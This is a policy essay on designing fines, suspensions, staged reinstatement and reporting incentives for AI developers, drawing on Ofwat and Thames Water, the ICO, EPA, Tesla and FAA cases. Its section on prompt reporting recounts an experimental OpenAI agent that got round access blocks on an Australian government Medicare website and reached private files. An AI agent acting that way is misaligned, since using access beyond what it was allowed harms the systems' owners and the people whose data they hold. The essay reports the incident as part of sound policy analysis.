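A partial suspension can become a full one in practice. The order against Anthropic covered only foreign nationals, but the company couldn't separate them from its other users. Cruise lost only its driverless permits in one state, then chose to stop everywhere. A regulator that wants a developer to keep some ability to fix safety failures therefore needs to know whether the company can carry out a partial order, and whether it is likely to halt more than the order requires.

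The main technical advantage of a partial suspension is that the developer continues to get data from real use. Suppose a driverless car makes a particular mistake once in every 100,000 rides. A company that gives 500,000 rides a week would expect to see the mistake five times a week. With only 1,000 test rides a week, the company would wait almost two years on average to see it once. The data from real use helps only if the mistake can happen in the part of the service that is still running.

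Fresh data matters less when the developer can already reproduce the fault. Anthropic had Amazon's report and could repeat the bypass in its own tests, much as Cruise had the recording of its crash. But Anthropic could not watch ordinary programmers use the new classifier before Fable went back on sale, which may be one reason the classifier blocked too many harmless requests. A suspended company also has a strong motive to choose the repair that will satisfy the regulator soonest, even if a slower one would work better for users.

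When one country blocks a product, the developer loses only the profit it earns there, which may not justify a full repair. Suppose a full repair costs $30 million, and a chatbot earned $1 million a month in profit from three countries before they blocked it. The repair would pay for itself only if the blocks would otherwise have lasted at least 30 months. A filter for those countries alone might cost $200,000 and pay for itself in six days. If every country blocked the chatbot and the developer lost $100 million a month, the full repair would pay for itself in nine days. The blocks in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines may have given xAI a reason to build a filter for users there, but they could not by themselves make a worldwide repair worth the money.

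A full suspension puts much more pressure on the developer, but the damage depends on what else the company sells. Anthropic had other models and large cash reserves. Cruise had a single service and one main source of money, which makes it the closest of these companies to a one-product start-up. It was also the only one whose suspended service never returned.

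## What happens when regulators hold back fines

If fines take money that organisations need for repairs, those that escape a fine should repair their failures sooner or better. Two British regulators have recently held back fines. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) largely stopped fining public bodies for data breaches, and the water regulator, Ofwat, gave Thames Water longer to pay its fines and is considering whether to waive some future ones.

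### The Information Commissioner's trial

John Edwards, the UK Information Commissioner, ran a trial of lower fines for public bodies from June 2022 to June 2024. His office, the ICO, replaced most fines with reprimands, which are formal criticisms with no financial penalty, and began publishing them. Public bodies received 60 reprimands during the trial, up from 39 in the previous two years, although the pandemic makes those years a poor comparison.

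The ICO's *Post-implementation review* (2024) lists 12 cases in which the policy reduced or removed a fine. The fines totalled £1.2 million, but could have reached £23.2 million without the policy. The largest, £750,000 for the Police Service of Northern Ireland, came four months after the trial ended, so fines during the two-year trial totalled less than £500,000. The £23.2 million figure is uncertain because the organisations could have argued for lower fines.

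Almost half of the saving went to the Department for Education, which avoided a £10 million fine after an outside company used a database of learning records for commercial purposes. The department spends tens of billions of pounds a year, so it could have paid the fine and still repaired the fault. The Department for Work and Pensions told the reviewers that a fine would not have directly affected its frontline services, because the law requires it to serve everyone who qualifies. A fine would have hurt smaller bodies more, and one said that an ICO fine would have left it unable to support a victims' group or tackle a particular type of crime.

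### What public bodies said they changed

The ICO's own economists carried out the review. They had not designed or run the trial, but they were judging their employer's policy. They gathered views from more than 150 people outside the ICO, mostly data protection officers, who advise organisations on following data protection law. Their main survey at the end of the trial covered 22 officers in central government and the devolved administrations.

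Ten of the 22 said their organisation had introduced or improved procedures because of the ICO's approach. Five reported changes for other reasons, and seven reported none. Seven of the ten departments in a follow-up survey changed their own procedures after the ICO reprimanded the Department for Work and Pensions for releasing information it should have blacked out. The Ministry of Defence was not fined over its backlog of requests from people who wanted to see their data, but it said the ICO's public reprimand had helped it find the resources to deal with the problem.

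However, organisations often began repairs as soon as they discovered a breach. One said it had dealt with nearly everything in its reprimand before receiving it. It would probably have made those repairs whether the ICO had fined it, reprimanded it or done nothing.

Officers outside central government were more critical. The ICO had concentrated its extra advice and meetings on central departments, so councils, hospitals and police forces mostly got lower fines without the extra help. Several officers said they now found it harder to argue for staff and money. One had avoided publicising the policy so that colleagues would still fear a fine, and a health trust said in its feedback that the approach had done "more harm than good". These officers have more influence when managers fear the regulator, so they may have exaggerated the harm. But they also see how managers divide the budget. If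 they are right, the policy left their organisations with more money but made managers less likely to spend it on data protection.

Critics outside government pointed to a more serious breach in February 2022, when a Ministry of Defence official accidentally leaked the details of almost 19,000 Afghans who had asked to move to Britain, many of them at risk from the Taliban. The ICO decided not to penalise the ministry. In November 2025 more than 70 organisations, lawyers and academics asked MPs to investigate what they called a collapse in the ICO's enforcement. The leak happened before the trial began, so the policy can't have caused it, but the case shows that a public body can do serious harm without being fined.

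### Whether breaches fell

The number of breaches that public bodies reported to the ICO rose during the trial. The table, based on the ICO's *Post-implementation review annexes* (2024), separates central government, which got most of the ICO's help, from other public bodies.

| | Breaches reported in the year before the trial | In the trial's second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central government | 220 | 200 | −9% |
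| Other public bodies | 4,195 | 5,312 | +27% |

These figures are weak evidence that lower fines worked when the ICO also offered help and backfired when it didn't. Reports from central government fell by only 20, and the Crown Prosecution Service, whose reports fell from 37 in 2021 to one in 2023, could account for all of that. The rise elsewhere could mean more breaches, more cyberattacks or more honest reporting. The ICO's economists had not expected these figures to show the policy's effect, partly because a breach can take years to be discovered.

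The trial also had no comparison group, because the ICO reduced fines for the whole public sector at once. If it had reduced fines for a randomly chosen half of England's councils and kept fining the rest as before, it could have compared the two groups' later breaches and spending on data protection.

The review also doesn't show what happened to the £22 million that public bodies saved. Edwards had expected more spending on data protection in return. The reviewers found that central government was dealing with the ICO more often, but that evidence of extra spending was "less apparent". They concluded that the trial was neither a straightforward success nor a failure.

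In *Statement on the public sector approach*, Edwards (2024) announced that he would continue the policy and cited several repairs that followed reprimands, including a council's new procedures to stop staff wrongly disclosing information about children. In November 2025, after a consultation, the ICO clarified which organisations the policy covers and when it might still fine them. The ICO's *Regulating for impact with our public sector approach* (2025) credits the policy with "faster remediation". The Ministry of Defence said the ICO's involvement had added urgency, but the trial did not compare repair times with and without fines.

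The trial is weak evidence for sparing AI developers from fines. Edwards can take a complaint about a government department to its senior officials or to Parliament, and many officers said that their leaders feared public criticism. A private developer may care less about such criticism, as xAI's response to the Grok scandal suggests.

### Thames Water's penalties

Thames Water supplies about 16 million people and owes more than £20 billion. In May 2025 Ofwat imposed penalties of £122.7 million on the company. These were £104.5 million over its wastewater business and £18.2 million over dividends (Katz, 2025, *Letter from Lord Katz to Baroness Blower 13 November 2025*). The company has paid the first fifth under its instalment plan and has £98.2 million left to pay.

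Ofwat had already held back once. In 2024 Thames lost the investment-grade credit ratings that its licence required. Ofwat could have taken enforcement action but instead accepted undertakings, which are binding promises to put things right, according to Good Law Project (2026), a campaign group.

Chris Weston, Thames Water's chief executive, has warned that large fines deter investors. Investors may well hesitate to fund new pipes if the company might have to spend their money on penalties for old failures. MPs on the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee expect the company's penalties to exceed £900 million over the next five years. The committee's *Reject Thames Water investors and ensure new regulation prevents repeat* (2026) calls this cycle of fines and failures a "doom loop".

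### Whether fines caused the shortage

Fines are a small part of Thames Water's financial problems. According to Thames Water (2026), the company invested £2.7 billion in the year to March 2026, so the whole £122.7 million penalty equals about 17 days of investment. Interest costs far more. Westminster Brief's *Future of Thames Water* records a statement by an MP who had intervened in a court case over the company's borrowing. The MP said it paid £338 million in interest in the six months to September 2025. That was £133 million more than a year earlier, so the increase alone was larger than the penalty.

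Penalties of £900 million over five years would average £180 million a year, or about a quarter of the interest bill at that rate. Thames could not easily absorb even this, because in the year to March 2026 it spent £1.1 billion more than it took in, not counting new borrowing. Fines would make the shortage worse, but the company would be short of money even without them.

Much of the debt built up under earlier owners. When the government privatised the water companies in 1989, it cleared their debts. Helm argues in *Water after the Cunliffe Commission* that Thames Water's owners then borrowed against the company to benefit shareholders and invested too little in its network. The dividends that led to the £18.2 million penalty came to about £169 million, more than the two May 2025 penalties combined. Weston told MPs, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, that the crisis had been "decades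 in the making". He blamed flaws in regulation as well as the company's management, which had gone through five chief executives in five years.

### Bargaining over future fines

Thames Water's creditors are now the ones asking for relief. London & Valley Water, a group of more than 100 creditors holding about £17 billion of the company's debt, wants to take it over. In October 2025 the group offered more money, but only if Ofwat accepted softer targets on pollution and leaks. The Independent's *Thames Water lenders submit new rescue plan to avoid nationalisation* called the offer an "effective ultimatum".

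By April 2026 Ofwat was planning to accept undertakings from Thames Water instead of new fines until 2030, according to City AM's *Thames Water could dodge fines under controversial new Ofwat deal*. Ofwat could still investigate and set penalties, but Thames Water would spend the money on fixing its breaches instead of paying it to the Treasury. The Environment Agency, a separate regulator, could still fine the company or take it to court.

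Critics said this would reward failure. Left Foot Forward's *Thames Water fine reprieve sparks outrage over "rewarding failure"* (2026) reported that the bosses of other water companies were likely to object, because many of their shareholders had put in cash to help those companies meet their commitments. The GMB union said customers could no longer trust Thames Water's promises. In June Emma Reynolds, then Environment Secretary, also objected to the plan, warning in Defra's *Environment Secretary of State's letter to Ofwat* (2026) that customers would pay higher bills in return for weaker standards and that the company would delay some investments by up to a decade.

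In Eastern Eye's *Could Thames Water's £10bn rescue deal leave Britain with an even bigger*, the creditors reply that they are not to blame for the failures, because they have never controlled the company or received dividends from it. The former shareholders have already written off their investment, so relief would do little for them. But it could teach lenders that lending to a heavily indebted utility is fairly safe, because the regulator will reduce its fines if it gets into trouble.

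In early December 2026, Thames Water's creditors submitted a plan they called final. They would invest £3.5 billion, lend at least £6.5 billion more and write off £6.4 billion (40%) of the debt owed to them. They would also set aside £1.47 billion to fix problems at the company, up from £858 million in their previous offer, in return for a temporary waiver of some performance penalties. LBC's *Thames Water creditors submit final £10bn rescue plan to get Government backing* reports that Thames Water supports the plan and that Ofwat is still reviewing it.

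The fund would be larger than the £900 million in penalties that MPs expect, so it could pay for more repairs than the fines would prevent. But this depends on how much of the money is new. If the company would have had to spend £1 billion of it anyway to meet its legal duties, the creditors would be adding only £470 million.

Refusing the earlier offers seems to have helped. In 2025 the creditors offered to write off 20% of what they were owed, and they have since raised that to 25%, then 30%, and now 40%. The wait has also been expensive. Thames Water needed a £3 billion emergency loan at 9.7% interest and then another £2.4 billion to stay in business until autumn 2027. LBC's *Thames Water unveils proposals to push back debts* (2026) reports that the company also plans to postpone repaying more than £12 billion until March 2028.

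Ofwat has not granted Thames Water relief from future fines, so we cannot yet say whether such relief would improve repairs. We can learn little from the delay in collecting the May 2025 penalty. Thames Water increased its investment by 20% in the year to March 2026, but the unpaid £98.2 million would cover less than two weeks of that spending.

### Why expected relief can weaken a firm

Even if relief from a fine helps one failing firm, it can change how other firms manage their money. Suppose an AI developer has $100 million in cash and a 30% chance of a $40 million fine. Its owners could pay themselves a $50 million dividend, but they gain $8 million by leaving that money in the company because it avoids expensive loans later. If the regulator always collects its fines, the expected fine is $12 million whether or not they take the dividend, so they leave the money in the company.

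Suppose the regulator waives fines for developers with less than $60 million in cash, to protect their ability to make repairs. The dividend reduces the developer's cash to $50 million, so the owners avoid an expected fine of $12 million and give up $8 million. They take the dividend, and the developer has half as much money when its next model fails. The owners would do the same if they thought a waiver was only 70% likely, because the expected saving would still be $8.4 million.

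Economists call the general problem moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when someone else will bear part of the losses. The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for a version of it in state-owned firms, which had little reason to control spending because they expected the government to rescue them.

The ICO spares a hospital a large fine because it is a public body, whatever the state of its reserves. The policy therefore doesn't reward managers for being short of money, though it may still make them less careful about data, as some officers complained. Thames Water's creditors, by contrast, want relief partly because the company is financially weak, and its owners had some control over how weak it became.

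Ofwat could argue that Thames Water is a special case. In a February 2026 letter to MPs, its then interim chief executive called the company's position "uniquely challenging" and promised a public consultation on any change to its licence or the rules (Walters, 2026). But the Independent Water Commission, which the government set up to review the industry, had already suggested a general power that could let a future regulator waive or defer penalties for companies going through a turnaround, according to Oxera (2025). The MPs who described the "doom loop" rejected this idea because they expected the public to see it as rewarding failure. They wanted the regulator to step in sooner instead, with powers such as ordering a company to raise new money from shareholders.

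### A service that cannot stop

Thames Water can bargain because its customers can't switch to another water supplier. Ofwat therefore can't suspend its service, and if a fine pushed the company into insolvency, the government would have to deal with the consequences.

In Britain, the High Court can put an insolvent water company into special administration, in which an administrator keeps the water running until the company has new owners. Creditors could lose much of their money, so the threat should make them accept tougher terms. Helm argued in *The end(less) game for Thames Water* that the regulator wanted to avoid special administration as much as the lenders did, because the regulator would lose control and its own mistakes would become clearer. If the lenders know this, the threat has less effect.

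The law makes special administration hard to use for poor performance alone, so ministers may have to wait until a company runs out of money. In September 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced plans for laws to make it easier to take failing water companies into public ownership. In *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* (2026), MPs on the EFRA Committee pressed the government to make special administration a genuine deterrent.

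### Which AI developers could bargain in the same way

Most AI developers have less bargaining power than a water company, because their customers can often switch to a competitor. California had little reason to rescue Cruise, for example, while Waymo was still carrying passengers. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a similar argument in November 2025 when he said there would be no federal bailout for AI, because the United States had at least five major frontier developers and if one failed, others would take its place.

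Sacks was responding to a debate about OpenAI, which is financially weak and has a very large number of users. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing for its computing. She then said the company was not seeking a government backstop, and Altman said it did not want guarantees for its data centres. OpenAI's losses and spending plans nevertheless make it the frontier developer most likely to say it can't afford a large fine. Its bargaining power would grow if many businesses and public services came to depend on its models and could not switch quickly.

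Anthropic could not plausibly claim to be short of money, but a government may still find it hard to do without one of its models. Demand for Mythos 5 from American companies and agencies gave officials a reason to ease the June 2026 suspension. A developer in that position may be able to negotiate shorter suspensions even when it has plenty of money.

A government might also punish a developer lightly because it needs another part of the same group. xAI's parent company, SpaceX, launches satellites and astronauts for the United States. Officials who wanted to punish xAI severely would have to consider whether this would strain relations with a company they could not quickly replace.

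Governments can reduce this bargaining power by arranging alternatives before a failure happens. A hospital system that had already tested a second company's model could switch if a regulator suspended the first. Special administration would be harder to copy, because an administrator who took over a frontier model would still need its engineers, and competitors could hire them away.

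## How sanctions can be set so that repairs still happen

On this third view, how a sanction affects repairs depends mainly on how the regulator designs the sanction. The regulator can delay a fine, cancel it once the company has made the repair, or collect it from shareholders instead of from the company's cash. A suspension can cover everything the company sells or only a single feature.

The best-known version comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), in which the American law professor Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite pictured enforcement as a pyramid. At the wide base, where most cases should end, an official tries to persuade the company to fix the problem. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then moves up through civil penalties, criminal penalties and licence suspension to revoking the licence. The regulator moves back down when the company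 starts to cooperate.

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to try persuasion first because it is cheap, and because a company that intends to obey the law may stop cooperating if officials treat it as a criminal. But they expected persuasion to work only if the company believed something worse would follow if it refused. A regulator that can only persuade a company or close it down has little influence, because companies know it will hardly ever close one. Under their approach, only companies that are unwilling to make repairs lose money and access to users.

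The pyramid works less well for a company that tries to fix a fault and fails. A developer that can't get enough computing power will miss a deadline just as an unwilling one would, and each further penalty leaves it less able to get that power. A regulator therefore needs to find out why a developer missed a deadline before escalating. Persuasion also takes time, which is acceptable for a model that flatters people but not for one that helps them build a weapon. The American paper mills in Shimshack and Ward's study did not detectably respond to formal notices without a fine, so persuasion may achieve little until the regulator has punished someone.

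### Raising fines for repeat polluters

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) escalates its penalties for air pollution. It classes a plant that breaks the rules as a "regular violator". If the breach is serious or the plant keeps offending, the EPA can name it a "high priority violator", which brings more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for repairs. The plant keeps that status until it has resolved every outstanding violation.

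Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated how much this system achieves. One plant they describe, a Texas oil refinery, became a high priority violator in 2011 after someone caused a leak by closing a valve that should have stayed open. When the refinery had another small release the next year, its fine was double what it would have been before. It then made two investments in pollution control and monitoring, and returned to normal scrutiny in 2013.

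The data covered 107,705 plants in seven polluting sectors from 2007 to 2013. High priority violators made a large investment in pollution control in 17.5% of quarters, compared with 4.9% for regular violators. The worst plants could have invested more often because they had more to fix, so the researchers built a model in which a violating plant decides each quarter whether to invest now or wait and face more inspections and fines. They estimated the costs that best explained the plants' actual decisions. For the most common type of plant, investing was about as costly as a $450,000 fine. They then changed the fines in the model and simulated the plants' decisions again.

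| Fines in the model | High priority violators | Average fine | Average pollution damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise with violator status, as now | 1.4% | $320 | $1.53 million |
| Same for all violators, total unchanged | 30.8% | $320 | $4.04 million |
| Same for all violators, pollution unchanged | 2.8% | $1,980 | $1.53 million |
| Doubled for high priority violators | 1.0% | $360 | $1.48 million |

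The average fines are per plant per quarter and include the great majority of plants, which pay nothing. With the same total in fines, a flat rate led to 164% more pollution damage than escalating fines. Keeping pollution at its existing level with a flat rate required about six times as much in fines. Escalation works better because a first offender pays little, which leaves it money for the repair, and it has a reason to make the repair because later fines would be much higher.

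Making the increase steeper helped much less. Doubling the fines for high priority violators reduced pollution damage by only 3.3%. Blundell and colleagues also modelled charging violators for the full extra harm their pollution caused. That reduced damage by 14%, but the plants paid 173 times as much in fines.

These results come from a simulation, and the estimate for higher fines is imprecise, with a plausible range of about $1,500 to $6,800. The flat-rate versions also removed the other costs of high priority status, so they don't isolate the effect of the fines. More importantly for repairs, no plant in the model closes because of its fines or runs out of cash. The study therefore shows that escalation can achieve the same result with less money, but not that it helps firms make repairs they otherwise couldn't afford. *When Threats Become Credible* (Blundell 2020), a study of enforcement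 in Florida, provides some real-world evidence that escalating penalties affect whether plants comply.

Repairs at these plants often failed at first. Of the high priority violators that had invested in the previous quarter, 49% returned to full compliance, 26% became regular violators and 25% remained high priority violators. An AI regulator that automatically escalated penalties after one failed repair would often punish companies that had tried to fix the problem.

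Escalating penalties suit frequent, minor breaches, such as late incident reports. They work poorly for a fault that could cause a disaster the first time it occurs, because the regulator may never get the chance to impose the higher penalty.

### Tesla's stayed suspension

California used a stayed suspension to make Tesla change its advertising. Tesla had sold driver-assistance features under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", although drivers had to supervise the cars. An administrative judge found the names misleading and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. In December 2025 the Department of Motor Vehicles accepted the findings but reduced the penalty, as California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) explains. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence, and said it would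 suspend the dealer licence for 30 days only if Tesla failed to deal with the term "Autopilot" within 60 days.

Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) reported that the California DMV's director wanted to give Tesla "one more chance". Tesla could either drop the name or confirm that its cars could drive without a person actively monitoring them. It dropped the name from its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla would not have to serve either suspension.

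Tesla kept its factory and its sales throughout the stay, so it lost no money, staff or data. The threat of suspension also seems to have worked. The department filed its accusations in November 2023, over marketing dating back to May 2021. Tesla then softened "Full Self-Driving Capability", but was still using "Autopilot" when the ruling came. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) argued that the company stopped only after regulatory action and a ruling. Tesla played down the case, saying that no customer had come forward to complain.

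But Tesla only had to change some words. A developer with a faulty model might need months of research to meet the conditions of a stay, and might not know at the start whether it could. A company can also make the smallest change that satisfies the order. Tesla did not have to make its cars any safer, although drivers who no longer see the word "Autopilot" may pay more attention. A stay also leaves the public exposed until the deadline, so it suits dangerous faults only if the regulator combines it with immediate protection.

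### Fines that leave money for the repair

Paying a fine in instalments lets a developer keep the cash it needs during the first months of a repair. Thames Water is paying its penalties this way. However, the owners may take money out of the company before the later payments fall due. A regulator can reduce this risk by banning dividends until the fine is fully paid and demanding the whole balance at once if the company misses a repair deadline. Evidence that instalments lead to faster repairs is hard to find, so the case for them rests mostly on arithmetic, as with the start-up that could afford its repair only by spreading out its fine.

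A regulator can also scale the fine to what the company can pay. In England and Wales, the Sentencing Council's guideline on health and safety offences, in force since 2016, sets starting points by turnover. In the most serious category, these are £250,000 for a firm with turnover of up to £2 million and £4 million for one with turnover of £50 million or more. Judges must then consider how the fine would affect the organisation's ability to improve its conditions and comply with the law. They should normally reduce the fine substantially if a public or charitable body shows that paying it would significantly affect its services.

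This turns Edwards's argument about public bodies into a test that a court can apply, and requires the organisation to prove its case. It would have helped few of the large departments that the Information Commissioner spared. But turnover is a poor measure of what an AI start-up can pay, because a laboratory with $1 billion from investors and almost no customers would count as a tiny firm.

Under the EPA's rules, a fine has one part for the seriousness of the violation and another for the money the plant gained by breaking the rules. The EPA can lower the fine if the plant has little money, but not on the grounds that compliance is unusually expensive for that plant. An AI regulator could similarly collect whatever a developer gained by skipping safety tests, then delay or reduce the rest if the developer opened its accounts and showed that it needed the money for repairs.

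Some settlements require a company to spend part of the penalty on repairs. In 2024, the phone company T-Mobile settled with the US Federal Communications Commission over several data breaches, agreeing to pay a $15.75 million fine and spend another $15.75 million on security. This keeps half of the money available for repairs, but a company may count spending it had already planned, so the regulator would need to compare the promised spending with the company's earlier budgets.

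Requiring a company to spend money on safety does not guarantee a repair. In July 2022 T-Mobile agreed to spend an extra $150 million on data security over two years, as part of a class-action settlement over an earlier breach. That November an attacker began copying data from 37 million accounts. The case shows why a regulator should require a result, such as passing a security test, as well as a set amount of spending, though the new spending had hardly started and may not have been wasted.

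### Outside checks on a repair plan

A corrective action plan reserves a company's money and staff time for an agreed list of repairs. It can fail if the list is wrong or if nobody checks the work properly. A 2012 order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Facebook to hire an outside assessor to review its privacy programme every two years. The accountancy firm PwC found that Facebook's controls had worked effectively between February 2015 and February 2017, although Facebook had learned during that period that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking the order.

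Brundage and colleagues propose ways to make outside checks of AI developers more reliable. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to the company, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and choose their own tests instead of confirming the company's. They would test the model, look at training records and interview staff. Their conclusions would lapse when the model or its safeguards changed, which can happen within days.

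They also set out four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company says. Only the fourth could rule out serious deception by the company, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. A regulator that lifts a suspension based on an audit today must therefore still trust the company to some extent. It can reduce its need for that trust by running some tests itself and fining the company heavily for misleading an auditor.

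### Suspending only the dangerous part

A narrow suspension lets a company keep earning money and collecting user data from the rest of its business, as Waymo does on city streets. The FTC took this approach in December 2023 with Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. It imposed a five-year ban on the chain's use of facial recognition for security. The shops stayed open, which mattered to a company already in bankruptcy and to the people who relied on it for medicine.

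Rite Aid could remove cameras from its security system without changing how it sold medicine, but the parts of a general-purpose AI model are harder to separate. A developer can close its medical service, but people may still ask its ordinary chatbot about drug doses. The regulator should therefore describe the behaviour that must stop and test whether users can still get it elsewhere in the product, because a company might otherwise just move the feature to another menu.

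The Rite Aid order also required the company to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms it had developed from them. Deletion protects the people in the images, but a similar order could destroy the evidence an AI developer needs to find the cause of a fault. The developer could instead restrict access to the data to repair staff and investigators, and delete it when they have finished.

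An order can make similar exceptions for people and tests. The June 2026 order against Anthropic made no exception for foreign engineers. The ban on training nurse aides can outlast the failure that caused it. A better order would name the work that may continue, such as internal testing, and let the regulator quickly approve named staff. To stop a developer from passing off a commercial service as a test, the regulator could limit the number of users, ban charges and require a record of every session. The regulator would also need to check the test environment, since the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test.

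### Returning to service in stages

Staged reinstatement gives engineers new data from users before the whole public is exposed again. The size of each stage should depend on how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault used to appear in one conversation in every 10,000. If the repair had done nothing, the chance of seeing no fault in *n* conversations would be

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If a fault used to appear once in 10,000 conversations and the repair did nothing, a trial of 10,000 conversations would still have about a 37% chance of showing no fault, so a clean result would prove little. With 30,000 conversations, that chance falls to about 5%. A trial with 5,000 conversations a day would therefore need at least six days without a fault before the regulator could be reasonably confident that the repair had helped. For a fault that used to appear once in a million conversations, the same trial would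 take 600 days, so the developer would need to search for the fault deliberately.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took a staged approach with Boeing. After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited Boeing to making 38 of the planes a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, after reviewing the production lines. Boeing could keep its factories and workers while it fixed its quality problems. But it made far fewer than 38 planes a month for much of 2024, partly because of a strike, so the limit may have had little effect that year.

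Both developers and regulators could abuse a staged release. A developer could choose easy users for the first trial, or watch it far more closely than it would watch a full release. A cautious regulator could keep adding stages until the company ran out of money. Both abuses become harder if the order sets the tests and the maximum length of each stage in advance.

### Lower penalties for prompt reporting

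On 18 June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got round access blocks on an Australian government website that holds Medicare statistics. It reached private files, though officials believe it saw no personal information. OpenAI found out in August, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. The company told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the message went to a generic inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency that runs the website took another five days to alert Australia's cyber security centre, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

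On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the incident and said it would create an AI safety regulator. ACS's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that fail to report security incidents quickly. Companies that report in time are expected to get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics. The government will also consider making it a crime for a developer not to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm.

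The review asked the government only to consider mandatory reporting with a time limit. By 20 November the government had not set the size of the penalties, and it planned more consultation before anyone drafted a law, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). A parliamentary committee has since proposed a more precise form of protection. Under its proposal, as described in the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), regulators could not impose penalties using information that companies had to give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. They could still investigate independently and punish a company for what they found.

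The committee's version protects the report, but a company might doubt the value of this because investigators could still use the report to work out where to look. A reduced penalty protects the company itself, which gives it more certainty but may let it off for carelessness.

If a company knows about a fault that nobody else has found, the regulator has to reduce the fine a lot to persuade it to report. Suppose a developer would owe $80 million if the regulator found the fault, which has a 25% chance of happening. Staying quiet would cost the developer $20 million on average. If the regulator halves the fine for a prompt report, reporting costs $40 million, so the developer stays quiet. The reduction would have to exceed 75% to make reporting cheaper. But if the regulator adds a $120 million fine for hiding the fault, staying quiet costs 25% of $200 million, or $50 million, so reporting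 at half the original fine is cheaper.

For decades, American aviation has waived some penalties for pilots who report their own mistakes. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which passes them on without names. If the FAA later discovers the violation, it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence, provided that they reported it within ten days and it was not deliberate. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots with another violation in the past five years. NASA has received more than two million reports, so people clearly use the scheme, but that figure doesn't measure how many accidents it has prevented.

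An AI scheme could copy those limits and add a condition that the company make the repair. It could also cover near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as an event that caused or could have caused harm, so a developer would report some faults before anyone got hurt. However, at least half of the delay in the Medicare case came before OpenAI knew about the breach. Leniency for prompt reports would not shorten that part of the delay unless it also made companies look harder for faults.

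Outsiders may find a fault before the developer does, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Some hesitate to look because a developer could sue them or close their accounts. Brundage and colleagues recommend a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who test or audit AI systems in good faith. It would cover auditors only if they followed established best practice, and lawmakers would have to write it so that nobody escaped liability for real harm. The protection would give developers more help in finding failures without changing the penalties for them.

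### Making executives and owners pay

A penalty on the people who run or own a company does not reduce its operating budget. In June 2025 Ofwat used a new law to ban bonuses for top executives at six water companies, including Thames Water. The ban affects the people who set the budget without taking money from repairs. But a company can raise basic salaries to make up for lost bonuses, and good managers may avoid a company in trouble, which is when it most needs them. With less than two years of results, it is too early to tell whether the ban has reduced pollution.

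Under Coffee's proposal, a company would pay its fine in shares, so its owners would bear the loss. Suppose a developer is worth $1 billion and has 100 million shares. To pay a $50 million fine, it creates about 5.3 million new shares and gives them to a public fund, which then owns 5% of the company. The existing owners lose $50 million, and the company keeps all its cash.

A company that pays a fine by issuing new shares to a government fund may find it harder to raise its next investment, because investors will worry about further dilution. This kind of fine also works badly for a private company whose value nobody can measure reliably. If the fund held its shares for years, the government would profit from the company it was regulating, so the fund should probably sell them as soon as it can. Employees who own shares would also lose money, and they might include the engineers needed for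 the repair. A regulator could let the company compensate those employees with new shares at the other owners' expense.

### Which company should have to make the repair

Many AI products come from at least two companies. One trains a general-purpose model, and another adapts it for hospitals or law firms. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this arrangement. The general developer first decides how much to invest in performance and safety. The specialist then adds its own work and sells the product, and the two companies share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

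A weak minimum safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the product less safe than no rule at all. Suppose that, without a rule, the general developer brings safety to 6 on some scale and the specialist raises it to 10. The regulator then requires the specialist to reach 9. The general developer can now save money by stopping at 4, because the specialist must still reach 9. The specialist does more work than before, but the product ends up at 9 instead of 10.

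This never happens in the model when the rule applies only to the general developer. Well-chosen minimums for both companies can raise safety and increase both firms' profits, because each can invest without worrying that the other will do less. Laufer and colleagues prove these results for a particular family of cost functions and treat safety as a single number. They assume strict penalties for missing the minimum and leave out how a penalty affects a company's finances.

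The model gives regulators a reason to be careful about fining only the company that sells the faulty product. A small firm that makes hospital software usually can't retrain the AI model its product is built on. It can add a filter or withdraw the product, but the AI model's developer has the training records and the engineers. If the regulator fines only the small firm, it takes money from one company while the other has the means to fix the cause. A duty on both would let the small firm protect patients at once while the developer made the lasting repair.

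### One fault under three sanctions

A hypothetical mid-sized developer has $60 million in cash. It earns $10 million a month and spends $12 million. Its model sometimes gives dangerous drug doses, but only in a medical service that brings in $1 million a month. The repair costs $4 million a month and takes six months if the whole product stays in use. The developer can't raise more money until it has fixed the fault.

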